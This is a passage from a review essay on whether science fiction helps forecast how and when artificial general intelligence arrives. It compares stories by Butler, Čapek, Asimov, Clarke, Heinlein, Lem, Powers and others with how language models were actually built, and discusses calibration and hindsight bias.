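# Speculative Fiction and Imagination in Forecasting Artificial General Intelligence

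## What does it mean to forecast AGI through fiction?

Writers described thinking machines long before engineers could build them, and many of their stories give some explanation of where the machine's intelligence came from. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a real machine of this kind, one that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Governments, investors and AI companies want to know when and how AGI will arrive, and they mostly rely on surveys of researchers, prediction markets and projections from computing power. Fiction is a less common source, and its value depends on whether a novelist who has never trained a neural network can say anything useful about how general intelligence will arise.

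*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists science fiction among the methods that can complement quantitative forecasting. Language models drafted most of this review for the research organisation RAND, and its human authors checked it. The review credits science fiction with predictive value for "discontinuous change", meaning breaks from a trend, and names cyberspace, ubiquitous social media and the attention economy as ideas that fiction explored first. Whether fiction has this value depends on what counts as a story's prediction and how such predictions are scored.

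### AGI, fiction, forecasts and scenarios

Definitions of AGI vary, and the choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In OpenAI's charter, AGI means highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025) define it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split intelligence into ten domains and adapt psychologists' tests to each. On these tests, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57%. Other definitions require a system that can automate AI research, or one that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour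 until 2116.

Part of that gap comes from conflating the first working system, its spread into ordinary use, and its visible effects on economies and politics. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains, though software spreads faster. Novelists tend to set their stories after society has changed, whereas AI researchers usually forecast the first working system, so their dates can differ widely without contradicting each other.

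Speculative fiction is set in a world that differs from ours in some imagined way, and science fiction is the kind most relevant to AGI. A forecast is a claim about the future precise enough to check, ideally with a date and a probability, such as "a 70% chance that an AI system will hold a pilot's licence by 2035". A scenario is a detailed account of one way events could unfold. It may read exactly like a short story, but its author offers it as possible or likely, not only as entertainment. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments use even numerical AGI forecasts much as they use scenarios, just as defence planners prepare for an unlikely attack without first agreeing on its probability.

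### What a story can supply

A story about AGI may contain a guess about how AGI will work, when it will arrive, or what its consequences will be, or it may contain a question that nobody had asked. Critics who say a novel "got AI right" seldom specify which of these they mean, and each needs its own test.

A mechanism guess is a claim about how general intelligence would come to exist. Engineers might write down the rules of thought or copy a brain one cell at a time, or a network might become intelligent once it grows large enough. To score a guess, we compare it with what engineers actually did, and we should give credit only for features that distinguish one route from another. "Somebody will build a very big computer" fits almost every route, so it should get almost no credit.

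Dates in science fiction films are a poor test of foresight because screenwriters choose them to suit a plot, not to make predictions. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, recalls that HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, went into operation on January 12, 1992, and that Skynet, the enemy in the early *Terminator* films, became "a new order of intelligence" on August 29, 1997. Measuring the error in these dates would also require people to agree on when AGI arrived.

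A story's predictions about the consequences of a machine can be tested by whether, once a similar machine exists, people and institutions respond as the writer supposed. In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), which his grandson retells in *Ways to think about AGI*, a networked home computer starts to answer any request, including one for an undetectable poison, and panic breaks out over its "censorship circuits". AI companies now face a version of that problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes safeguards meant to stop people from using the model to develop biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Leinster can be credited with anticipating this problem, whether or not his account of how the computer became so capable is right.

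A question is neither true nor false, so a story that raises one should be judged by whether it really raised the question first, whether anyone took it up, and whether the answer turned out to matter. In his robot stories of the 1940s, Isaac Asimov built puzzles around what a machine does when its built-in rules conflict. Engineers might well have come to that question without him, and giving credit for questions is hard because it requires guessing what people would have thought of anyway.

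### Keeping score

Philosophers of science distinguish between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it, which means showing that it is true or probable. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him while he was dozing, in a vision of a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accepted the structure because it explained their experiments. Much of the case for using imagination in forecasting rests on this distinction, since a novelist may be in a good position to find a hypothesis but not to support it.

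Hindsight selection is the habit of remembering the predictions that came true and forgetting the many that did not. Someone who remembers only the one dream in a thousand that came true will think dreams are prophetic. The RAND passage on science fiction can mislead readers in the same way, because it lists three successes but doesn't count the stories about technologies that never appeared. Without that count, readers can't tell whether science fiction writers had foresight or made so many predictions that a few were bound to come true.

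Where forecasters state probabilities, one can do better than anecdote. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: if it rains on seven in ten of the days to which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, her forecasts at that level are well calibrated. The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures the error of probability forecasts, and lower is better. In its two-outcome version one takes the probability given to each outcome, subtracts 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the one that did not, squares both results and adds them. A 90% forecast therefore scores

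(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if the event happens, and

(0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it does not.

The scale runs from 0 to 2, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.5 every time. (Some authors count only one of the two outcomes, which halves all these figures.)

A forecaster can't improve her expected score under this rule by exaggerating. If an event has a true probability *p* and she states *q*, her expected score is 2*p*(1 − *q*)² + 2(1 − *p*)*q*². Its slope as *q* changes is 4(*q* − *p*), so the score is lowest, and therefore best, when she states exactly what she believes. The score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration doesn't measure. If half the events in a set happen, a forecaster who says 50% each time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.5. One who correctly sorts the same events into a 90% group and a 10% group is also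 perfectly calibrated, but averages 0.18.

Novels don't come with probabilities, so to give one a Brier score, a reader must first turn its plot into claims and assign a probability to each. The score therefore depends partly on the reader's choices. Expert forecasts of AGI are also hard to evaluate. As Sarma and colleagues point out, AI experts have no track record on AGI itself, so nobody can yet say how well calibrated they are about it.

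### Degrees of technical insight

The novelist in the opening question knows nothing about neural networks, but many writers on AI know a good deal. Their technical insight, meaning their working knowledge of how people build and train AI systems, varies. William Gibson studied English literature and wrote *Neuromancer* (1984), his novel about hackers and a scheming AI, on a manual typewriter. Stanisław Lem studied medicine and learned about cybernetics, the mid-century science of control and feedback in machines and animals, largely by reading. Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University while he wrote his novels.

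A science degree doesn't reliably indicate where a writer falls on this range. Asimov had a doctorate in chemistry, which doesn't cover how to program a robot. Technical insight also goes out of date. A computer scientist writing in 1980 would have known most about programs that manipulate symbols according to hand-written rules, but the leading systems of 2026 work on a different principle.

### The route that AI has taken

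Those systems are neural networks, which are programs with a vast number of adjustable numeric settings. A training procedure repeatedly makes small changes to these settings to reduce the program's errors. Nobody writes down the rules by which the network reasons. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, much of it written by people. A network that has learned this is a language model. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's article that predicting the next token requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

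Researchers found that capability rises fairly regularly with computing power, so companies scaled up. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company trained its September model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, as well as audio and video. The data included synthetic data from OpenAI's earlier models and examples of office work that experienced professionals helped to create. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports, citing the company, that the training took more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that run neural networks.

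Further training turns the predictor into something people can use. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Anthropic also trains its models towards the values in a written constitution. Developers then run the model as an agent in a loop, where it chooses an action, such as clicking a button or running a program, reads the result and chooses the next action. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as the product of years of work on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and puts its ability to operate a computer first among its strengths.

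### Where things stand in late 2026

This approach has made considerable progress. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

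The same systems do better at some tasks than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, according to OpenAI's figures from November, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). In early September, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 "well below" its own human researchers and engineers.

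Some prominent figures in AI have suggested that AGI is already here. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch of Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, had earlier suggested something similar about existing models, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford dated the arrival of AGI to the language models of 2023, because these could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

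Others disagree. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh is confident that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. In the same article, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that no definition of AGI is stable enough to settle the matter. The test results partly support her. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, depending on whether the testing software preserved its reasoning between steps. The test's makers say that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Brockman himself called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this reply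 as proof that AGI is now a marketing term.

Joscha Bach's objection matters more than the dispute over the label for judging novelists' guesses about the mechanism behind AGI. Bach, one of the researchers who adopted the term AGI early on, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet, as today's models do. It would be much more compact than a human being, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. If he is right, general intelligence may still come by another route, and a story that failed to foresee language models has not been refuted. The novelists' guesses can already be judged if Agüera y Arcas is right, because the route is then known.

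## How did writers imagine that machine intelligence would arise?

Most writers imagined a different route to machine intelligence from the one AI companies took, which was to train a huge neural network on human writing. Foreseeing that route would have required a fairly specific guess, such as that the machine would learn to reason instead of following written rules, that it would learn mostly from text, or that making the same kind of network bigger would change so much. Training a network would also make a slow plot. Jo Lindsay Walton explains in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) that the data scientist starts the training algorithm and then does something else for minutes or weeks.

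### Selection among machines

Samuel Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler proposed that machines descend from the lever much as animals descend from simple ancestors, with "subservience to the use of man" in place of natural selection. People keep and improve the machines that serve them and abandon the rest. Inventors were also building in a "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he expected to become for machines what intellect is for us. He predicted that over the ages machines would surpass humans and keep them as people keep horses and dogs, on the whole kindly.

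Butler knew that machines don't breed. He argued that people breed them and have every reason to hand over more of that work to the machines, since nothing would please people more than "a fertile union between two steam engines".

Butler rewrote the letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator finds a country that has destroyed most of its machines. The chapter *The Book of the Machines* presents the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to destroy them. Its fictional author argues that anyone who saw the young Earth cooling would have thought it impossible for consciousness to develop there. Since it did, he reasons, later machines could become conscious even if present ones show little sign of it. He fears no existing machine, but he does fear the "extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are changing while animals and plants hardly change.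 He also imagines machines that hear without the help of a human ear and speak a language as intricate as ours.

Butler was not an engineer, and in the letter he regrets that he knows too little "both of natural history and of machinery" to trace the family tree he describes. His examples are levers, clocks, watches and steam engines. He doesn't mention a calculating machine, although Charles Babbage had designed a programmable one in the 1830s.

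Butler's selection differs from the training used in machine learning, although both improve machines by small steps towards a result that nobody designed. His selection works on whole machines, and a human inventor supplies every change. Training adjusts the weights, which are numbers inside a single network. Backpropagation calculates which way to move each weight, whereas selection tries out variants and keeps the survivors. AI companies do also drop unpopular models and build on the useful ones, as Butler supposed, but manufacturers of other products do the same, so he deserves very little credit for the mechanism. He deserves more for seeing that people would keep improving machines because each step is useful to whoever takes it.

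It is also unclear whether Butler meant this forecast seriously. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he denied that the machine chapters mocked Darwin and presented them as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at another book that he declined to name. He had also made a different forecast in a second newspaper article, which treated machines as extra limbs of the human body. He worked this view into *Erewhon* too, and it led him to a theory of heredity that he did believe.

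Alan Turing, a mathematician and a founder of computer science, took from Butler the idea that machines would win control. In a lecture of about 1951, he expected thinking machines to outstrip our "feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control, as in *Erewhon*. But he gave a different account of how they would arise. In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", he suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He compared the experimenter's changes to mutation and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection, which is close to Butler's selection by human use. His bibliography lists Butler's three chapters on machines, but he doesn't credit Butler with the comparison, and anyone who had read Darwin could have made it.

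### Manufacture and built-in rules

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920 and published in English in 1923. Its robots are made by chemistry. A physiologist called Rossum discovers a substance that behaves like living matter but has a different composition, and he wastes ten years trying to copy a man down to the last gland. His younger relative, an engineer, then leaves out everything that a worker doesn't need, including the wish to play the piano, and starts production. The factory has troughs that mix the paste for a thousand robots at a time, vats for livers and brains, and a mill that spins nerves. In David Wyllie's translation (2010), the manager compares the assembly room to a car factory and adds that new robots must get used to the idea that they exist. After a kind of schooling, they can recite an encyclopedia but never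 think of anything new.

Čapek's robots are intelligent because they have simplified human brains, whereas today's AI took only a loose analogy with neurons from anatomy. The robots can recite an encyclopedia but can't think of anything original, which may remind modern readers of critics who have often accused language models of reciting without thinking. The resemblance is poor because language models generally don't contain the exact text they learned from, as Walton points out, and the models of 2026 have solved open problems in physics.

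In a 1935 newspaper column, translated in 1996 as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, Čapek, whom we remember for predicting intelligent machines, complained that the public imagined his robots full of wire and cogwheels. He had made them "by a chemical path", thinking as a "scientific layman" of the enzymes, hormones and vitamins that chemists were then discovering. He rejected "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people, which he thought an insult to life.

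Isaac Asimov's robots are made of metal and have "positronic brains", a phrase he chose because physicists had recently discovered the positron. He never explains how such a brain thinks. He focuses instead on controlling robots through three laws, which the SF Encyclopedia gives in its entry *Laws of Robotics*. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two.

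Asimov first stated all three laws in *Runaround* (1942), in which two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium and he doesn't come back. They gave the order casually, so his drive to obey it is weak, and his makers had strengthened his drive to protect himself because he was expensive. The selenium pool is dangerous, and at a certain distance from it the two drives cancel out, so he runs around it in circles. One of the engineers breaks the deadlock by putting himself in danger, which triggers the First Law.

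From the 1950s to the 1980s, many AI researchers tried to build intelligence out of explicit rules, so a reader in 1980 could reasonably have ranked Asimov's guess above every other writer's discussed here. The leading systems later came from a different approach. Anthropic's written constitution resembles the Three Laws but works differently. Asimov's laws are built into a robot's brain, and the robot cannot simply disregard them. A constitution guides training, which makes some behaviour more likely but guarantees nothing. Speedy's malfunction is the part of "Runaround" that has aged best. He gets stuck because his laws act as pressures of different strengths, which is closer to how a trained network balances competing aims than a list of commands would be.

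### Waking up

As computers and telephone networks grew, several writers imagined that a mind would appear once enough parts were connected. David Hipple, in *Encounters with Emergent Deities* (2020), quotes Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954), in which engineers link the computers of ninety-six billion planets. They ask the combined machine whether there is a God, and it replies that now there is.

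In Arthur C. Clarke's mid-1960s story "Dial F for Frankenstein", machine intelligence arises from the telephone network. Just after satellites link the world's telephone exchanges into a single system, every telephone on Earth rings at once. A group of telephone engineers work out that the system now has more switches than a brain has neurons, and that the ringing was the first cry of a newborn. Clarke probably knew more about the technology in his stories than most novelists did. He had a degree in physics and mathematics, had worked on radar during the Second World War, and had published a well-known proposal for communications satellites in 1945.

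Robert Heinlein, an engineer who had trained at the US Naval Academy, told a similar story in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966). The authorities on the Moon keep bolting more hardware onto their central computer. By its third year it has one and a half times as many "neuristors" as a human brain has neurons, and it wakes up. It calls itself Mike and wants somebody to explain jokes. (Heinlein put the brain at ten billion neurons. The usual figure is now about 86 billion, so Mike woke early.)

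Fiction comes close to the truth here, since capability did rise with size. Many people were surprised by how much they could gain by enlarging a network without changing its basic design. But size alone did nothing. As Walton notes, engineers usually start a network with random weights, and at that point it produces noise, however large it is. It becomes capable only because training measures and corrects its errors billions of times. Clarke's telephone exchange goes through no such process. The internet has also, in effect, tested his version, and no mind has appeared in it, although it joins far more switching elements than he or Heinlein imagined.

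Judging whether a machine is intelligent has also proved harder than it is in Heinlein's novel. His narrator knows that Mike is awake because Mike talks to him and plays pranks. In 2026, computer scientists can hold long conversations with a machine and still disagree about whether general intelligence has arrived.

### Self-improvement

The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He also thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a very large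 artificial neural network, so he guessed the mechanism better than most of the novelists did.

Good remarked that people seldom made his point outside science fiction, and science fiction had indeed made it. In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), machines already design their own superior successors. Vic Grout, in *The Singularity Isn't Simple! (However We Look at It)* (2018), describes fiction as leading the academics and correctly places the novelist Vernor Vinge ahead of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. But Good's paper came out sixteen years before Vinge's best-known story on the subject.

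In Vinge's story "True Names" (1981), hackers discover that their most dangerous opponent is a security program that was left running on a government network and slowly grew. His 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity", which quotes Good, lists four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: a computer wakes up, a network wakes up together with its users, people merge closely with their computers, or biologists improve the human brain. Listing several routes is honest forecasting, but a forecaster who names four deserves less credit when one proves right than if he had named only that one.

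Stanisław Lem took the idea of self-improvement further. In *Golem XIV*, published in parts between 1973 and 1981, the American military builds a series of ever larger computers to plan its wars. The fourteenth loses interest in strategy and starts lecturing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In its last lecture, it explains that a mind can reach a higher level by rebuilding itself, that each attempt may destroy it, and that minds on one level can't make themselves understood on the level below. Vinge faced the same problem as a novelist. In a 2012 lecture that Hipple quotes, he said it was hard to set a story after the arrival of superhuman minds, because ordinary people would no longer understand much of what was happening.

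Self-improvement explains only the later part of how machine intelligence would arise. It requires a machine that can already do AI research, and it doesn't explain where that machine came from. AI companies built such machines by training models on text, and only afterwards put them to work on AI research under human direction, as OpenAI does with its automated research intern. The loop that Good described has begun, but people are still part of it, whereas Lem's and Vinge's computers need no human help.

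### Upbringing

Ted Chiang has a degree in computer science and worked for years as a technical writer in the software industry. In his novella "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" (2010), a company breeds "digients", digital creatures with an artificial genome that lets them learn. It hires a former zookeeper to bring them up. Customers buy them as pets and tire of them. The company closes, the virtual world where the digients live goes out of fashion, and a few owners spend years trying to educate them and secure their future.

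Chiang builds the story on Ana's conclusion that experience is "algorithmically incompressible", so the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to acquire. Enthusiasts try to save time by running digients at high speed without human company, but this produces nothing of value.

Turing had suggested educating a machine sixty years earlier, but Chiang made it unusually clear how much time and effort this would take. The evidence has gone against his main point, because language models got a great deal of common sense from what people had already written down, without living through anything. A person reading for sixteen hours a day would need about 85,000 years to get through the training text for GPT-6 Astra. Chiang could reply that this text was still experience, though other people's, and that nobody compressed it very much. His picture fits the later stages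 of training better, where human experts show the model how to do office work and rewards correct its behavior, although no single person like Ana spends twenty years on it.

### Machines that read and write

Stories about machines that produce text long predate language models, and they bear the most striking resemblance to current AI. In Roald Dahl's "The Great Automatic Grammatizator" (1953), Adolph Knipe, an engineer and failed author, reasons that grammar follows rules almost as strict as those of mathematics, so a calculating engine could store words instead of numbers and arrange them by rule. He adds a stock of plots, buttons to select the style of a given magazine, and, for novels, a pedal to control the passion. He then pays authors to sign contracts agreeing to stop writing and let him use their names. By the end, the machine writes half of the fiction published in English, and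 the narrator, who hasn't signed, can hear his children crying with hunger.

Dahl's machine reflects the computing of its time. In 1952, Christopher Strachey programmed a Manchester computer to compose love letters by inserting random words into fixed sentence patterns. The Grammatizator is a more ambitious version of that program. Knipe built the rules of grammar into it, which the builders of language models don't do.

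Lem considered more carefully what a writing machine would need. In *The Cyberiad* (1965), the inventor Trurl collects 820 tons of books on cybernetics and 12,000 tons of poetry to build an electronic poet. He realises that the program in a poet's head comes from the poet's civilisation, which comes from earlier ones, and so on back to the beginning of the universe, so he simulates the universe. The machine can write a tragic poem about a haircut in which every word begins with the same letter. It ruins the living poets and runs up a huge electricity bill.

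Lem's joke rests on a good argument that nobody can write well without knowing a great deal about the world the writing describes. Agüera y Arcas makes much the same point about predicting the next token. But Lem missed the short cut of giving the poetry to the machine. Trurl instead reads all 12,000 tons of it himself, as research.

In Richard Powers's novel *Galatea 2.2* (1995), machine intelligence arises from training a neural network on literature. A novelist, also called Richard Powers, spends a year at a scientific institute, where a neuroscientist named Philip Lentz bets his colleagues that he can train a network to pass a master's examination in English literature within ten months. Powers reads the canon aloud to successive versions of the network, and backpropagation adjusts its connections when it answers badly. The early versions struggle with simple sentences. The eighth, Implementation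 H, begins to ask questions of its own, including what it looks like, and Powers names it Helen. After learning what human beings do to one another, Helen goes silent. She returns for the examination, writes a few lines in reply to a speech from Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, says in effect that this is an awful place to arrive halfway, and shuts herself down. The human student who took the same examination wins. Lentz then tells Powers that he was the subject of the experiment, which was meant to see what a man could come to believe about a machine.

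Powers was the closest of these writers to the technology that succeeded. He had started out in physics, worked as a programmer, and knew the University of Illinois institute on which he modelled the one in his book. The mechanism he used already existed. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had made backpropagation famous in 1986, and in 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman had trained a small network to predict the next word in simple sentences. Powers's contribution was to take this work seriously as a path to a machine that could discuss literature, when many AI researchers preferred other methods.

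In *Galatea 2.2*, Powers imagined a neural network, Helen, that learns from human writing, picks up abilities its makers didn't plan, and is tested in words. No other novel considered here anticipates as much of how machine intelligence actually arose, but there are still large differences. Helen has a tutor who teaches her from great books, whereas language models learned mostly from whatever people had put online. Predicting the next word, which became central to training language models, isn't the main part of her training. She also learns from far less text. If her tutor had read aloud to her for eight hours a day for ten months, he would have got through some 22 million words, or about 30 million tokens. GPT-6 Astra was trained on over 300,000 times as much. A reader who took the novel as a forecast would have expected the breakthrough to come from a patient teacher and a clever arrangement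 of networks, and would have been surprised that it took data centres.

### The guesses side by side

Some writers didn't explain how machine intelligence would arise. Murray Leinster's Joe, a home computer that will answer any question, is an ordinary assembly-line machine with a tiny manufacturing flaw. Leinster says nothing more about the flaw, since he needed Joe to be clever and was more interested in what the neighbours would ask.

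| Story | Where the intelligence comes from | Author's background | Compared with AI's actual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, *Erewhon* (1872) | People select and improve useful machines | Classics, sheep farming | Mismatch; true of technology in general |
| Čapek, *R.U.R.* (1920) | Chemists make simplified human workers | Philosophy, journalism | Mismatch |
| Asimov, "Runaround" (1942) | Unexplained brain with built-in laws | Chemistry | Matches an earlier, rule-based approach |
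| Leinster, "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) | A manufacturing flaw | Writing, inventing | No real mechanism |
| Dahl, "The Great Automatic Grammatizator" (1953) | Stored words, plots and rules of grammar | Oil business, air force | Right product, wrong method |
| Clarke, "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1960s) | A network grows large enough | Physics, radar | Size matters, but nothing trains it |
| Lem, *The Cyberiad* (1965) | Simulated history of the universe | Medicine, cybernetics | Right about world knowledge, wrong source |
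| Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | A computer gains enough parts | Naval engineering | Size matters, but the waking is unexplained |
| Lem, *Golem XIV* (1973–81) | Ever larger computers; minds rebuild themselves | Medicine, cybernetics | Partial, and only for the later stage |
| Vinge, "True Names" (1981) | A program left running grows by itself | Mathematics, computing | Partial, and only for the later stage |
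| Powers, *Galatea 2.2* (1995) | A neural network learns from literature | Physics, programming, English | Closest match; wrong on scale and teaching |
| Chiang, "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" (2010) | Years of upbringing | Computer science | Partial; text replaced most of the years |

Twelve stories are too few to show that writers' predictions became more accurate as they learned more about computers, even if the last column seems to suggest it. Clarke and Vinge knew a great deal about computers and were still wrong, and later writers could draw on later science.

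### Choosing the winners afterwards

A worse problem with the table is that it includes *Galatea 2.2* because language models succeeded. If engineers had reached AGI by scanning brains, critics would be rereading a different novel. If each story had only a 1% chance of resembling the real route by luck, the chance that at least one of 500 unrelated stories would do so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Writers borrow from one another, so a hundred stories about robot uprisings amount to far fewer than a hundred independent guesses, but there are many thousands of science fiction stories. We should therefore expect to find a novel like *Galatea 2.2* whether or not novelists have any foresight.

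I don't think luck is the right explanation of Powers himself, who got his mechanism from scientists. 

Loose matching makes the problem worse. Grout informally sorts the technology of *Star Trek* into things that came true, things that didn't, and things the writers failed to foresee. He puts the "tricorder", a hand-held scanner, in the first group because we have mobile phones, and even includes tractor beams and cloaking devices "in limited form". His list shows how loosely a generous reader can match fiction to real technology. It is harder to reinterpret what the writers missed as a success. Grout finds no clear sign of an internet in *Star Trek*, or in Michael Moorcock's *Dancers at the End of Time* novels of the 1970s, whose characters can do almost anything but must fly across the planet to see what is happening there.

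A fairer test is whether these stories could have helped a reader predict how machine intelligence would arise. In 1995, she could have read about it arising from rules in Asimov, from size in Heinlein, from runaway programs in Vinge and from trained networks in Powers. She could not have told from the fiction alone which to believe. To choose well, she would have needed to know how neural network research was progressing, which she could have learned by reading Elman instead.

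A count of the mechanisms by which machine intelligence arises in a fair sample of science fiction, including forgotten works, would help answer this question. The large surveys of AI in fiction had other purposes. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, in a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, drew on some 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and grouped them by hopes and fears, such as the hope for a life of ease and the corresponding fear of obsolescence. Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues (2022) sorted 115 AI systems from science fiction mainly by how intelligent and how human they are. Neither survey shows how often writers imagined a machine that learns from data.

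### Slow to notice machine learning

Writers of recent fiction didn't have to foresee machine learning, because neural networks had been winning competitions and getting heavy newspaper coverage since the early 2010s. Yet Walton, who read widely in the short science fiction of roughly the following decade, found it "curiously slow, even reluctant" to take up the subject. Writers kept asking whether a machine can feel, love or rebel, responding more to Čapek, Asimov and Clarke than to engineers.

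Despite its title, Hugh Howey's story "Machine Learning" (2018) has only one short passage on learning from data. It is about robots who build a space elevator and rise up against their masters. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), a scientist wants to open up the "black box" of an artificial girl's mind. Researchers call neural networks black boxes because their weights don't translate into reasons a person can follow. But Klara narrates the whole book and explains herself very well, and Walton objects that she is opaque only in the way people are. Jeff Hewitt's "The Big Four vs. ORWELL" (2023) does feature a language model, but one that keeps a perfect copy of every book it has read. The story reinforces many readers' mistaken belief that real models do the same.

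Walton also names exceptions, including Nancy Kress, Ken Liu and several Chinese writers. In Brian K. Hudson's "Virtually Cherokee" (2023), an AI learns through live storytelling in Cherokee instead of from a fixed body of text. Another group of stories is about "the algorithm" or "the platform" that scores, watches and schedules people, rather than a thinking machine.

This is one critic's reading, not a count. Walton compares the genre to a charming, semi-retired expert who hasn't kept up and corrects those who have, but concedes that many robot stories were about slavery, work or love rather than AI. Walton also expected ChatGPT to change matters quickly, perhaps before the essay was in print. Still, if authors were slow to describe a technology that was already in their phones, it is hard to believe that the genre is especially good at foreseeing the next one.

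### Consequences without mechanisms

The same writers were often better at predicting the consequences of machine intelligence than how it would arise. Leinster's account of Joe offers no useful engineering, but he foresaw the trouble over dangerous requests. Grout lists the story, under Leinster's real name of Will Jenkins, among early descriptions of something like the internet. Dahl was wrong about how machines would write, but he anticipated a quarrel over authors' livelihoods. Lem anticipated the electricity costs of running his machine bard. Lentz's hidden experiment in *Galatea 2.2* concerned people who become convinced that a program has an inner life, which is now a practical question for companies that sell chatbots.

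Čapek thought intelligent machines absurd, but he worked out their economics. The managers in his play have cut the price of a robot from $10,000 to $150 in fifteen years. A robot replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, so every factory must buy robots or fail. One manager expects universal unemployment, and another expects an end to poverty. Neither has happened on anything like that scale, but both predictions resemble those in current debates about AI and jobs.

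One plausible reason writers guessed consequences better than mechanisms is that guessing a mechanism requires knowing which of many technical ideas will work, and nobody knew that in 1920 or 1946. Guessing a consequence requires knowing how employers, customers and jealous neighbours behave, which novelists study for a living. But consequences are also easier to match to later events. "People will lose their jobs" fits nearly every route to AGI and many other inventions, and a two-hundred-page story will contain dozens of consequences for each mechanism. Failed predictions are just as easy to find. Butler, Čapek, Clarke and many of their successors all had machines take over the world, and a critic who praises Leinster for his censorship circuits has to count those failures too.

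## How accurate are science fiction writers when their predictions are checked?

In 2022 Arb Research, a small consultancy, checked predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, counting failures as well as successes. When predicting at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke were right a little under half the time, and Heinlein about a third of the time. The predictions came from essays, interviews and popular science books rather than stories, so the percentages measure how accurate the writers were when they were trying to predict the future. The predictions in their fiction may have been more or less accurate.

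In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky explains why he commissioned the study. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics kept replying that nobody can predict so far ahead. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how good past thinkers were at prediction, and warned against picking only those famous for having been right. Karnofsky vaguely remembered hearing of a "Big Three" of science fiction, so he googled the phrase and used the names he found. These writers are known for their stories, so their fame shouldn't depend much on whether their nonfiction predictions came true. Some selection bias may remain, since a writer whose futures soon look silly is probably less likely to become a classic.

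### Scoring the Big Three

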